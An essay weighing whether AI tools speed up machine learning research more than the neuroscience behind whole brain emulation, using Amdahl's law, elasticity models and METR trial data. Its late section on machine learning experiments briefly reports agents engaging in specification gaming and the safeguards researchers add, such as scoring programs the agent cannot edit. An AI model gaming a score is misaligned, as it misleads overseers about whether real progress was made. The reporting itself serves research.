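# Whether AI tools speed up machine learning research faster than they speed up neuroscience

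## The two research programmes and the plan to finish emulation first

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. None exists yet for any animal, and most of the work towards one is neuroscience on tissue and living animals. A second, far larger research programme aims to build de novo AI, which people design and train from scratch rather than by copying a brain. People in both programmes now use AI tools to write code and analyse data. Some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI would like emulation to arrive first, so it matters a good deal to them which programme the tools help more.

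### Emulation and simulation

The field's founding plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), came out of a 2007 workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program emulates an old machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Their basic idea was to scan one brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

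They also gave a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let its output be O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, so no model could pass the strict test for long. They suggested requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

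*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with the example of a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely produce a plausible invention, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so the model is a simulation.

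How much detail a brain emulation needs is an open scientific question. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful model may also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question only experiments can settle. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they list minimum properties for what they call a "minimal brain emulation". A model with those properties is a candidate, and its accuracy has to be measured separately.

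### What it takes to emulate a brain

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. It connects to other neurons at synapses, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's 2026 essay on the prospects for human brain emulation.

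Emulation needs three capabilities. The first is neural recording, which means measuring the activity of neurons in a living animal while it perceives and acts. Researchers either insert electrodes into the brain or use a microscope to film neurons engineered to make a protein that lights up when the cell is active. Electrodes detect individual spikes but record a few thousand cells at most. The optical method can record about a million cells in a mouse's cortex, but usually too slowly to separate one spike from the next.

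Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals.

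The third capability is running a model. Modellers represent each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. They tune these numbers until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. Then they test the model against recordings they did not use for tuning, or connect it to a simulated body and watch what it does. If the model does not match, they go back to the laboratory for the missing measurement, so even the computational step leads to more work with animals and microscopes.

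Sandberg and Bostrom argued that researchers could emulate a brain without a theory of how it produces intelligence, if they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they were right, emulation is mainly a problem of measurement, and the history of the worm fits that view. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times what the worm needs. There is still no good worm emulation, because nobody has the data to set the parameters.

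### What it takes to build AI from scratch

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, named computing hardware and AI research as two inputs to "de novo AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects.

Machine learning research now centres on artificial neural networks. Their name and some of the early ideas behind them came from biology, but researchers build them without measuring brains. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. In late 2025 the largest networks had on the order of a trillion parameters. During a training run, computers feed the network examples, compare its output with the desired output and repeatedly shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The algorithms specify how the arithmetic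 is arranged, how the parameters change and what counts as an error. Computing power limits the size of the network and the number of examples it can process.

Afterwards the developers test the network on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm can change some code, train a small network, check the score, and keep the idea or drop it. Large runs cause delays because they tie up expensive chips for a long time, but no step involves growing, healing or slicing tissue. Eth pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers test more algorithms, and that better algorithms can in turn help engineers design chips.

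In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had the advantage of a well-defined goal, while AI researchers had no clear metric of how far they were from success. That comparison has since reversed. AI developers still lack an agreed measure of the distance to human-level intelligence, but they can use scores to tell quickly whether a new version is better than the last. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems in brain emulation.

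### The emulation-first strategy

The emulation-first strategy is a proposal to achieve whole brain emulation before human-level de novo AI. Its proponents worry that developers will build very capable AI before they know how to align it, that is, to make it pursue aims people would endorse. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether a deliberate push could bring emulation forward, so that software with human values would already exist to reduce the danger. The organisers, from a non-profit that supports neurotechnology, said the plan depends on AGI not being extremely close, a concerted effort being able to speed emulation up significantly, and the push not creating new risks or ethical problems.

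Eth argues for the strategy on the grounds that a copied brain would bring compassion and other human values with it, whereas the makers of de novo AI would have to work out how to specify them. Emulated researchers, thinking faster than biological ones, could then take on the more dangerous job of designing de novo AI safely. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that a four-year lead over a rival would provide four thousand years of thinking time if emulations ran a thousand times faster than people. The argument relies on copying well-chosen individuals, but Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, pooled from many brains and without anyone's memories or personality. Schons has also become less sure that emulation would help with AI risk at all. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence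 revolution might happen*, Bostrom thought the work would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is based on a similar fear about partial progress.

### The size of the two efforts

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, though they warn that such numbers are hard to pin down. The total is probably still under 5,000 if it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

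The AI company Anthropic alone is larger than that. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its personnel expenses for the first half of the year were $3.152 billion, which Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts at more than $100,000 per person per month. Foresight Institute, one of the few funders explicitly interested in emulation as a safety measure, gives $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology aimed at safe AI, according to its *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025). At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, that would cover its staff costs for about seven hours.

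Hardware is another factor. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of this and Microsoft for about $170 billion, figures that also appear in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap, though no plausible correction would close it. Anthropic employs lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, and the four companies' capital spending covers data centres that serve customers and things unrelated to AI. Ordinary neuroscience laboratories also produce much of what emulation needs but aren't counted as part of the effort.

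Because the field is small, modest sums could make it several times larger. Schons's optimistic budget is about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation and tens of billions for a human one, with wide error bars on both. The human figure is a small fraction of what those four companies expect to spend this year. Money can pay for more microscopes and people, but it may not shorten the experiments themselves.

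### Which programme gains more

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience contribute to brain-like AI as well as emulation, so advancing them might bring about brain-like AI first. The problem is more acute with AI tools, because the companies that make them are also developing de novo AI.

The tools in question are pre-transformative, meaning that they help with research but cannot yet replace human researchers altogether. The restriction matters because a system that could replace them would already be human-level de novo AI in the relevant sense, which would end the race between the two programmes.

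A speed-up is the pace of work with AI tools divided by its pace without them. The relative speed-up is the speed-up of AI development divided by the speed-up of the neuroscience that emulation needs. Suppose that without tools de novo AI would take A years to reach human level and emulation would take E years, and that the tools speed up the two programmes by constant factors a and e. Emulation finishes first only if E/e is less than A/a, that is, if the relative speed-up, a/e, is less than A/E. If de novo AI would take ten years without tools and emulation would take thirty, A/E would be one third, so for emulation to finish first the tools would have to speed up neuroscience more than three times as much as they speed up AI development. Tools that sped up both equally would leave the order of arrival unchanged.

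Much depends on what a and e measure, and people routinely confuse three quantities. The speed-up of a task is the easiest to observe. According to Schons, proofreading one mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more. If new software cut that time from 40 hours to four, the speed-up of that task would be ten.

A researcher's overall speed-up depends on all of their work. Someone who spends half of a 40-hour week proofreading would now finish that part in two hours instead of 20, but the rest would still take 20 hours. The whole week's work would take 22 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

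The speed-up of a field is how much sooner the whole community reaches some stated result, such as a validated emulation of a fruit fly. It can be smaller still. If everyone is waiting for recordings from living animals, faster proofreading may hardly move the date, even though every proofreader gets more done. Similarly, an AI developer who writes the code for an experiment in a fifth of the time still has to wait for chips to run it on. The a and e in the inequality are speed-ups of fields, so timing a single task cannot measure them.

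Speed is also different from the value of the output. People with a faster tool often take on jobs they would previously have skipped as not worth the trouble. If software produces in an hour an analysis that would have taken a researcher a week by hand, the task speed-up is very large, but she may never have meant to spend that week, and the analysis may be worth little more than an hour of her time. A tool can also improve the output without saving any time. For example, a tool that halves the errors in a connectome without changing its completion date gives a speed-up of exactly one.

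## How faster tasks add up to a faster field

### Amdahl's law

The proofreader whose tool was ten times as fast, but whose week went only 1.8 times as fast, is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share b of it g times as fast without affecting the rest. The first part now takes b/g and the rest still takes 1 − b, so the speed-up of the whole job is

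1 / (b/g + 1 − b).

If a tool speeds up tasks that take a fraction b of someone's working time, the remaining 1 − b takes as long as before. The overall speed-up therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − b), even if the tool is infinitely fast. Someone who spends half the week proofreading could work at most twice as fast with a proofreading tool.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, in a paper against building computers out of many processors working side by side. For about ten years, about 40% of the instructions that computers executed had gone on managing data, or "housekeeping". Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Since the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, extra processors could raise output to at most five to seven times that of a single processor.

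The same arithmetic applies to research. In an invented example, tools make 80% of the work of AI development ten times as fast, but only 30% of the neuroscience that emulation needs. AI development then goes about 3.6 times as fast and neuroscience about 1.4 times, a relative speed-up of about 2.6. By the inequality in the previous section, emulation would finish first only if, without tools, it would take less than 38% as long as de novo AI. If the tools did their share of the work instantly, AI development would go 5 times as fast and neuroscience still only about 1.4 times. The relative speed-up would be 3.5, the ratio of the share of neuroscience that tools don't speed up (70%) to the share of AI development they don't speed up (20%).

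### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law holds for a fixed set of tasks, but researchers can change which tasks they do. If code becomes faster to write, someone who used to plan one experiment carefully might run ten rough ones instead. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one research input can make up for less of another. If one kind of work becomes g times as fast, people end up doing g^s times as much of it relative to the other kind.

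Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used a standard economic model of this in a July 2026 note. Let x and y be the amounts of the two kinds of work a researcher does, each relative to the amount before the tools came. Output is

Y = [b·x^r + (1 − b)·y^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s,

where b is the share of time that the first kind of work took before the tools. The researcher has a fixed number of hours and divides them so as to make Y as large as possible. If a tool makes the first kind of work g times as fast, output rises by a factor of

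U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1)).

When s is 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The two kinds of work are then combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When s is very close to 1, g^(s−1) is approximately 1 + (s − 1)·ln g. The bracket is then approximately 1 + b(s − 1)·ln g, and raising it to the power 1/(s − 1) gives g^b.

The proofreader's tenfold tool gives a speed-up of 1.8 when s is 0, 2.3 when it is 0.5, 3.2 when it is 1 and 5.5 when it is 2. The gain grows with s because she can do more of the work that became faster and rely less on the work that did not. She has a reason to proofread more, because each hour now yields ten times as much, and a reason to stop sooner, because each further neuron adds less than the one before. If s is above 1, the first reason outweighs the second and she spends more hours proofreading. At exactly 1 they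 cancel out and her hours stay the same. Below 1 she spends fewer hours proofreading, although she still corrects more neurons than before.

The elasticity matters for tools that make some tasks ten times as fast, but it makes little difference for small improvements. For example, a tool that makes half of someone's work 10% faster raises output by about 5% whatever the elasticity.

The change in tasks also explains why people can honestly report very different speed-ups. In *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the speed-up on the old tasks is at most the gain in value, which is at most the speed-up on the new tasks. With s equal to 1, the proofreader would do her old week's work 1.8 times as fast, and the value of what she produces would be 3.2 times as high. Her new week's work, which includes ten times as many neurons, would have taken 5.5 weeks by hand. If asked how long her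 present work would have taken without the tool, she could truthfully say 5.5 weeks, but a speed-up of 5.5 is far too high as a measure of progress.

In the invented example, an elasticity of 1 in both fields gives speed-ups of 6.3 in AI development and 2.0 in neuroscience, so the relative speed-up rises from 2.6 to 3.2. An elasticity of 2 in both gives 8.2 and 3.7, and the relative speed-up falls to 2.2. But we have no reason to expect the same elasticity in both fields. If it is 1 in AI development and 0 in neuroscience, the relative speed-up is 4.6. If it is 0 in AI development and 1 in neuroscience, the relative speed-up is 1.8. The first case seems closer to the truth for emulation, because extra analysis cannot supply the strength of a synapse that nobody has measured.

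### An estimate from lines of code

Kwa applied the formula to a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI tools and that the tools help only with coding.

The eightfold figure, M, includes any change in how many hours researchers spend on code, so it isn't the speed-up of coding per hour. The model relates M to that speed-up, g, and to the researcher's speed-up, U, by the equation M = g^s / U^(s−1). For each value of s, Kwa could therefore work out g, and from that U.

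| Elasticity s | Coding speed-up per hour, g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, people will have cut their coding hours, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous gain per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people will have spent more hours on it, so the gain per hour must be modest.

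This stability is partly luck. Near s = 1, the effect of the elasticity on ln U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. The value here, eight, happens to be close. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the same formulas would give anything from 3.5 to 8.5 as s goes from 0.5 to 2. The method would therefore get less precise as code output grew, and there is no reason to expect output in another field to rise by a factor near 7.4.

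The result also varies much more with b. With s near 1, it is 8^b, which is 2.8 if coding used to take half the time, 2.0 if it took a third, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa chose a half as roughly the median of what people find reasonable, and acknowledged substantial uncertainty.

The other weak point is that an eightfold increase in merged code may not mean an equal increase in useful work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. The figure is also an average, so a few people who merge huge amounts of code could account for much of the increase.

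AI may write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, open-source developers did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without. The ten who completed both kinds added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa admits is sketchy, reduces it to 4.4. In a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, the researcher speed-up is 2.3 to 2.7 using the full eightfold figure and 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for the extra lines. But output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so extra lines probably don't explain most of it.

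Some of the new code performs new tasks that hardly matter. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks", on which the speed-up is much greater than the gain in value. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but the company had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of progress.

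Epoch AI, a research group, tried measuring output in hours of human work instead of lines of code. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This should correct for wordy code but not for low-value work, since an unnecessary feature also takes hours to write by hand.

The model also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa infers the value of code from how much of it people choose to produce, but some may produce so much because working with AI is fun. People are also poor judges of their own gains. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were using older tools and had little practice with them.

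Kwa's central guess is a researcher speed-up of 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush replied that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is nearer 2.5 times than eight. The formula then gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Other errors make the estimate too low, because AI surely helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. A researcher speed-up above two is plausible, but the count of merged lines can't rule out 1.6.

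Kwa also infers from the table that s is at least 0.5 and that Amdahl's law is too pessimistic about AI researchers. If coding and other research went together in fixed proportions, even an infinitely fast tool could only double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. A sceptic could equally assume that s is low and conclude that most of the extra code is not contributing to research.

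### Waiting, hiring and moving bottlenecks

So far b has been a share of someone's working hours, but the date at which a field reaches a result depends on the share of calendar time, which can be very different. If a team waits nine months for animals to grow and recover, then analyses the data for three, analysis might be 70% of the hours worked but only 25% of the year, because waiting takes little labour. A tool that makes analysis ten times as fast would then give a speed-up of 2.7 in working hours but 1.3 in calendar time. If the team can analyse one batch of animals while the next is growing, it gains even less calendar time, because only the analysis of the last batch delays the result.

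The waiting in this example is serial time, which more workers or machines cannot shorten because each step can't start until the one before it finishes. Kwa estimates a serial speed-up, in which AI is worth as much as having every researcher work U times as fast at everything. A parallel speed-up of the same size is worth only as much as having U times as many researchers. This normally helps less, because extra people can't start an experiment whose design depends on a result that isn't in yet.

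When work is easy to divide among people, a faster tool substitutes for the money to hire more of them. If tracing one neuron takes 40 hours, tracing a thousand takes 40,000 hours, and 400 proofreaders would finish ten times as fast as 40. Giving the 40 a tool that makes them ten times faster would bring the finish date forward by as much as hiring the other 360. In a well-funded field that would have hired them anyway, the tool cuts costs without changing the date. Brain emulation research has so little money that it probably would not have hired them, so for this kind of work the same tool may speed up neuroscience more than AI development.

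AI laboratories also wait, mainly for chips. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of AI research and development is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means computing power. This is the s = 1 formula applied to the whole laboratory. With the same chips, researchers who are 2.83 times as fast would make the laboratory 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to be about 3.5 times as fast to double its pace. Laboratories are buying more chips every year, but most of that growth should not count towards the speed-up from AI tools, since it would shorten the time to human-level AI even without them.

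The formulas describe a single improvement, after which a different part of the work is the slowest. In the hypothetical AI field, once tools make four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, the untouched fifth takes up 71% of the time. Making the tools twenty times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2, whereas halving the untouched work would raise it to 5.6. Amdahl said of computers that bottlenecks would not have been left in place if they were easy to fix.

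At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as staff began to merge more code, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In a test, the automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. So an AI company can sometimes use the same tools on the next bottleneck, which raises b. Neuroscientists can do that when the bottleneck is tracing or analysis, but less easily when it is an animal's recovery from surgery.

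### What a comparison would need

Comparing the two fields would require measuring how each divided its calendar time before the tools came, how much faster each kind of task has become, and how readily people can replace one kind with another. The usual formula requires time shares from before the tools. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) considers shares measured afterwards, which under Amdahl's law need a different formula, bg + 1 − b. After getting her tool, the proofreader who keeps to her old list of tasks spends only 9% of her time proofreading. Putting 9% into the usual formula would give a speed-up of 1.09, when the true figure is 1.8.

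One can estimate the elasticity, s, from the share of working time people spend on a task before and after they start using a tool. If the tool makes coding ten times as fast and coding falls from half of the week to a quarter, s is about 0.5, provided people divide their time sensibly.

The speed-up of a task, g, is hard to measure because a fair test needs people who will work without AI. In a follow-up to its early-2025 trial, METR (2026) found that developers increasingly avoided working without AI, and that some chose different kinds of tasks because of AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), removed the problem of task choice by giving everyone the same task, but it compared a newer AI model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over using no AI.

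Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies use software to track how researchers spend their time, and record how they divide computing power among activities and what share of their research budget goes to computing. Neuroscience would need similar records for microscopes and animals, including the weeks when researchers can only wait. Evaluators can also try to judge the pace of a whole laboratory, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is much harder in emulation, which has no standard tests and therefore no past scores to compare with.

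## Machine learning experiments and what AI tools do to them

A machine learning experiment tests whether a change to a model or its training improves the model. The whole experiment happens on computers, so a coding agent can attempt any part of it. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run programs and read the results.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a good small-scale example. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) made for AI. In an April analysis, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

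### One experiment, step by step

Many of the ideas behind experiments come from other people's work. Of the 31-fold gain in the speedrun, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and 1.6 to ones they invented. AI agents can also search for existing ideas. The agent described in *MLE Agents* (2026), which improves an industrial recommendation system, looks through the existing code and the published literature for designs worth trying. By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four used borrowed or adapted ideas, but so did many recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

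People usually still decide what the experiment is about. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines how 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including computer science, used ChatGPT. They often asked it to propose broad directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

Agents have taken over writing the code more completely than any other step. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), a model proposes an idea and then implements it as a coding agent, with the text of the idea as its only instruction. The recommendation agent edits the model's code and settings, and normally prepares seven variants in parallel each round. Agents also find mistakes. One of the four speedrun agents found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting,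 which people had missed for months.

A small training run comes next. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, each run uses an ordinary processor or a single GPU and should take less than 10 minutes, and the system kills it after 15. The recommendation experiments use 64 GPUs. Early ones took about 6–10 hours to train and evaluate, and later ones took a median of 3.54 hours, including time in the queue. The median later experiment therefore used at most 227 GPU-hours, compared with 0.19 for a record speedrun. If a GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, the speedrun would cost about 60 cents and that recommendation experiment up to $680.

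A program then scores the trained model. The speedrun uses validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. A run succeeds if the loss falls to 3.28. Scores and training times vary by chance between runs, so a careful comparison needs many runs. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a similar contest with small image classifiers, reports 200 runs of each solution.

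The simplest way to analyse an experiment's result is to follow a rule. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tries one idea per experiment, keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. It stops after 30 experiments, an hour, or about 15 experiments without improvement, whichever comes first. The agents in *A-Train* (2026) had more freedom. They looked for bottlenecks, devised tests of their own assumptions and revised their code without step-by-step prompts.

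Analysis still needs people when it has to produce a finding rather than just a decision to keep or drop a change. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The scientists in the ChatGPT study followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to have the output checked or revised.

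If the change looks good, the last step is a larger run. The system in *ScientistTwo* (2026) first reproduces a baseline on part of a benchmark, tries its highest-ranked ideas on the same part, and moves only those that consistently beat the baseline to the full benchmark. A-Train's agents similarly use local tests that need little computing to decide which changes deserve a full training run. In a July note on the cost of improving NanoGPT, METR (2026) pointed out that developers may not know how well a new training algorithm works on the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Few companies are likely to let an agent spend that much without approval.

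### Why the loop suits automation

Everything an AI agent needs for a machine learning experiment is in files, which it can copy exactly. Each run can start from the same state, several agents can work from that state at once, and an agent can undo a failed change by restoring the old files. A neuroscientist cannot return a mouse to an earlier state and try something else.

Because the score shows whether a change helped, the agent can keep working overnight without asking anyone. Prime Intellect, an AI company, left agents alone for between one and about four days on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest record claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, closed 8% of that gap in 1.1 days. Another agent had closed 7% after 24 hours and reached 28% by the end of its 3.7-day run.

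Automatic scores also help developers make better agents. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Agents therefore improve fastest at the parts of AI research with quick scores, which are also the easiest parts to hand to them. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong result on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

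### Chips, scale and misleading scores

Computing power limits how fast this loop can run. Suppose a researcher spends four hours writing the code for one of the recommendation experiments and then waits 3.54 hours for the result. An agent that wrote the code in ten minutes would make the coding 24 times as fast but the whole cycle only about twice as fast, cutting it from 7.5 hours to 3.7. Testing seven variants at once makes better use of the wait, but it requires 448 GPUs, and it doesn't help with an eighth idea that depends on the first seven results. In the speedrun, where a run takes less than two minutes, people's time is the main constraint, so a coding agent can shorten the cycle much more.

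METR's July note estimated the cost of making NanoGPT training faster. Answers from two prolific contestants implied that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, though METR treats this estimate as highly uncertain. METR then let several AI models work on the March 2026 code with continuous access to four H100 servers. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the models had no reason to limit their use of the chips.

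METR compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people only on budgets below this horizon. After spending more than $10,000, METR found horizons of between $0 and $3,000. One explanation is that agents find certain kinds of improvement cheaply and then run out of them, while people go on finding others. The agents used models from before the latest generation and worked without human help, so the figures probably understate what a researcher with a current agent can do.

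In the same runs, some scores were misleading even without cheating. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make steady progress, but when METR tested their final code again, it was no faster than the original. They had tried many changes and kept the ones that scored well by chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' changes.

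A real improvement on a small model may also fail to carry over to a larger one. NanoGPT has 124 million parameters, and the largest networks have about 8,000 times as many. Muon, a method of adjusting parameters during training that began in the speedrun, did carry over, and the developers of the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. Many smaller tricks probably won't carry over. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by METR, found in 2025 that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An agent that follows a keep-or-revert rule on small models would also throw away an idea that helps only large ones.

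The final training run of a leading model can occupy a large cluster for weeks or months. Agents can make the training code more efficient beforehand and watch for faults during the run, but much of the time is serial because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Developers can work on other things meanwhile, but anything they want to learn from the finished model has to wait.

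Agents also sometimes raise the score in ways the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. The post on the image-classifier contest describes Fable, the Claude model that set the record there, doing this. Experimenters now take precautions against it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the agent can read the scoring program but not edit it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, a separate evaluator runs the training script itself and ignores any existing results file. Such precautions work best when the task is narrow enough for someone to foresee the loopholes, and people still have to read the winning code.

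Some research work has no score, and choosing what to work on is the clearest case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on model capabilities (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of the tests useful.

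### Trials and surveys of individual workers

The loop shows which steps an agent can do, but not how much faster people work as a result. Most of the direct evidence on speed comes from METR and covers tasks and individual workers. METR also has a separate estimate for Anthropic as a whole, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks.

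METR's best-known result is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The study was careful, but it measured early-2025 tools, few of which could complete a whole task alone.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). At face value, these are speed-ups of about 1.2 times and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

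METR (2026) explained in February why the results of its trial should not be taken at face value. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the trial was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

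The remaining tasks had problems. One developer completed none of those assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not easily say how long either had taken. METR concluded that the raw figures were probably a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the new data as a sign that recent models materially speed up developers. That claim is plausible, but it rests more on what the developers told METR than on the trial.

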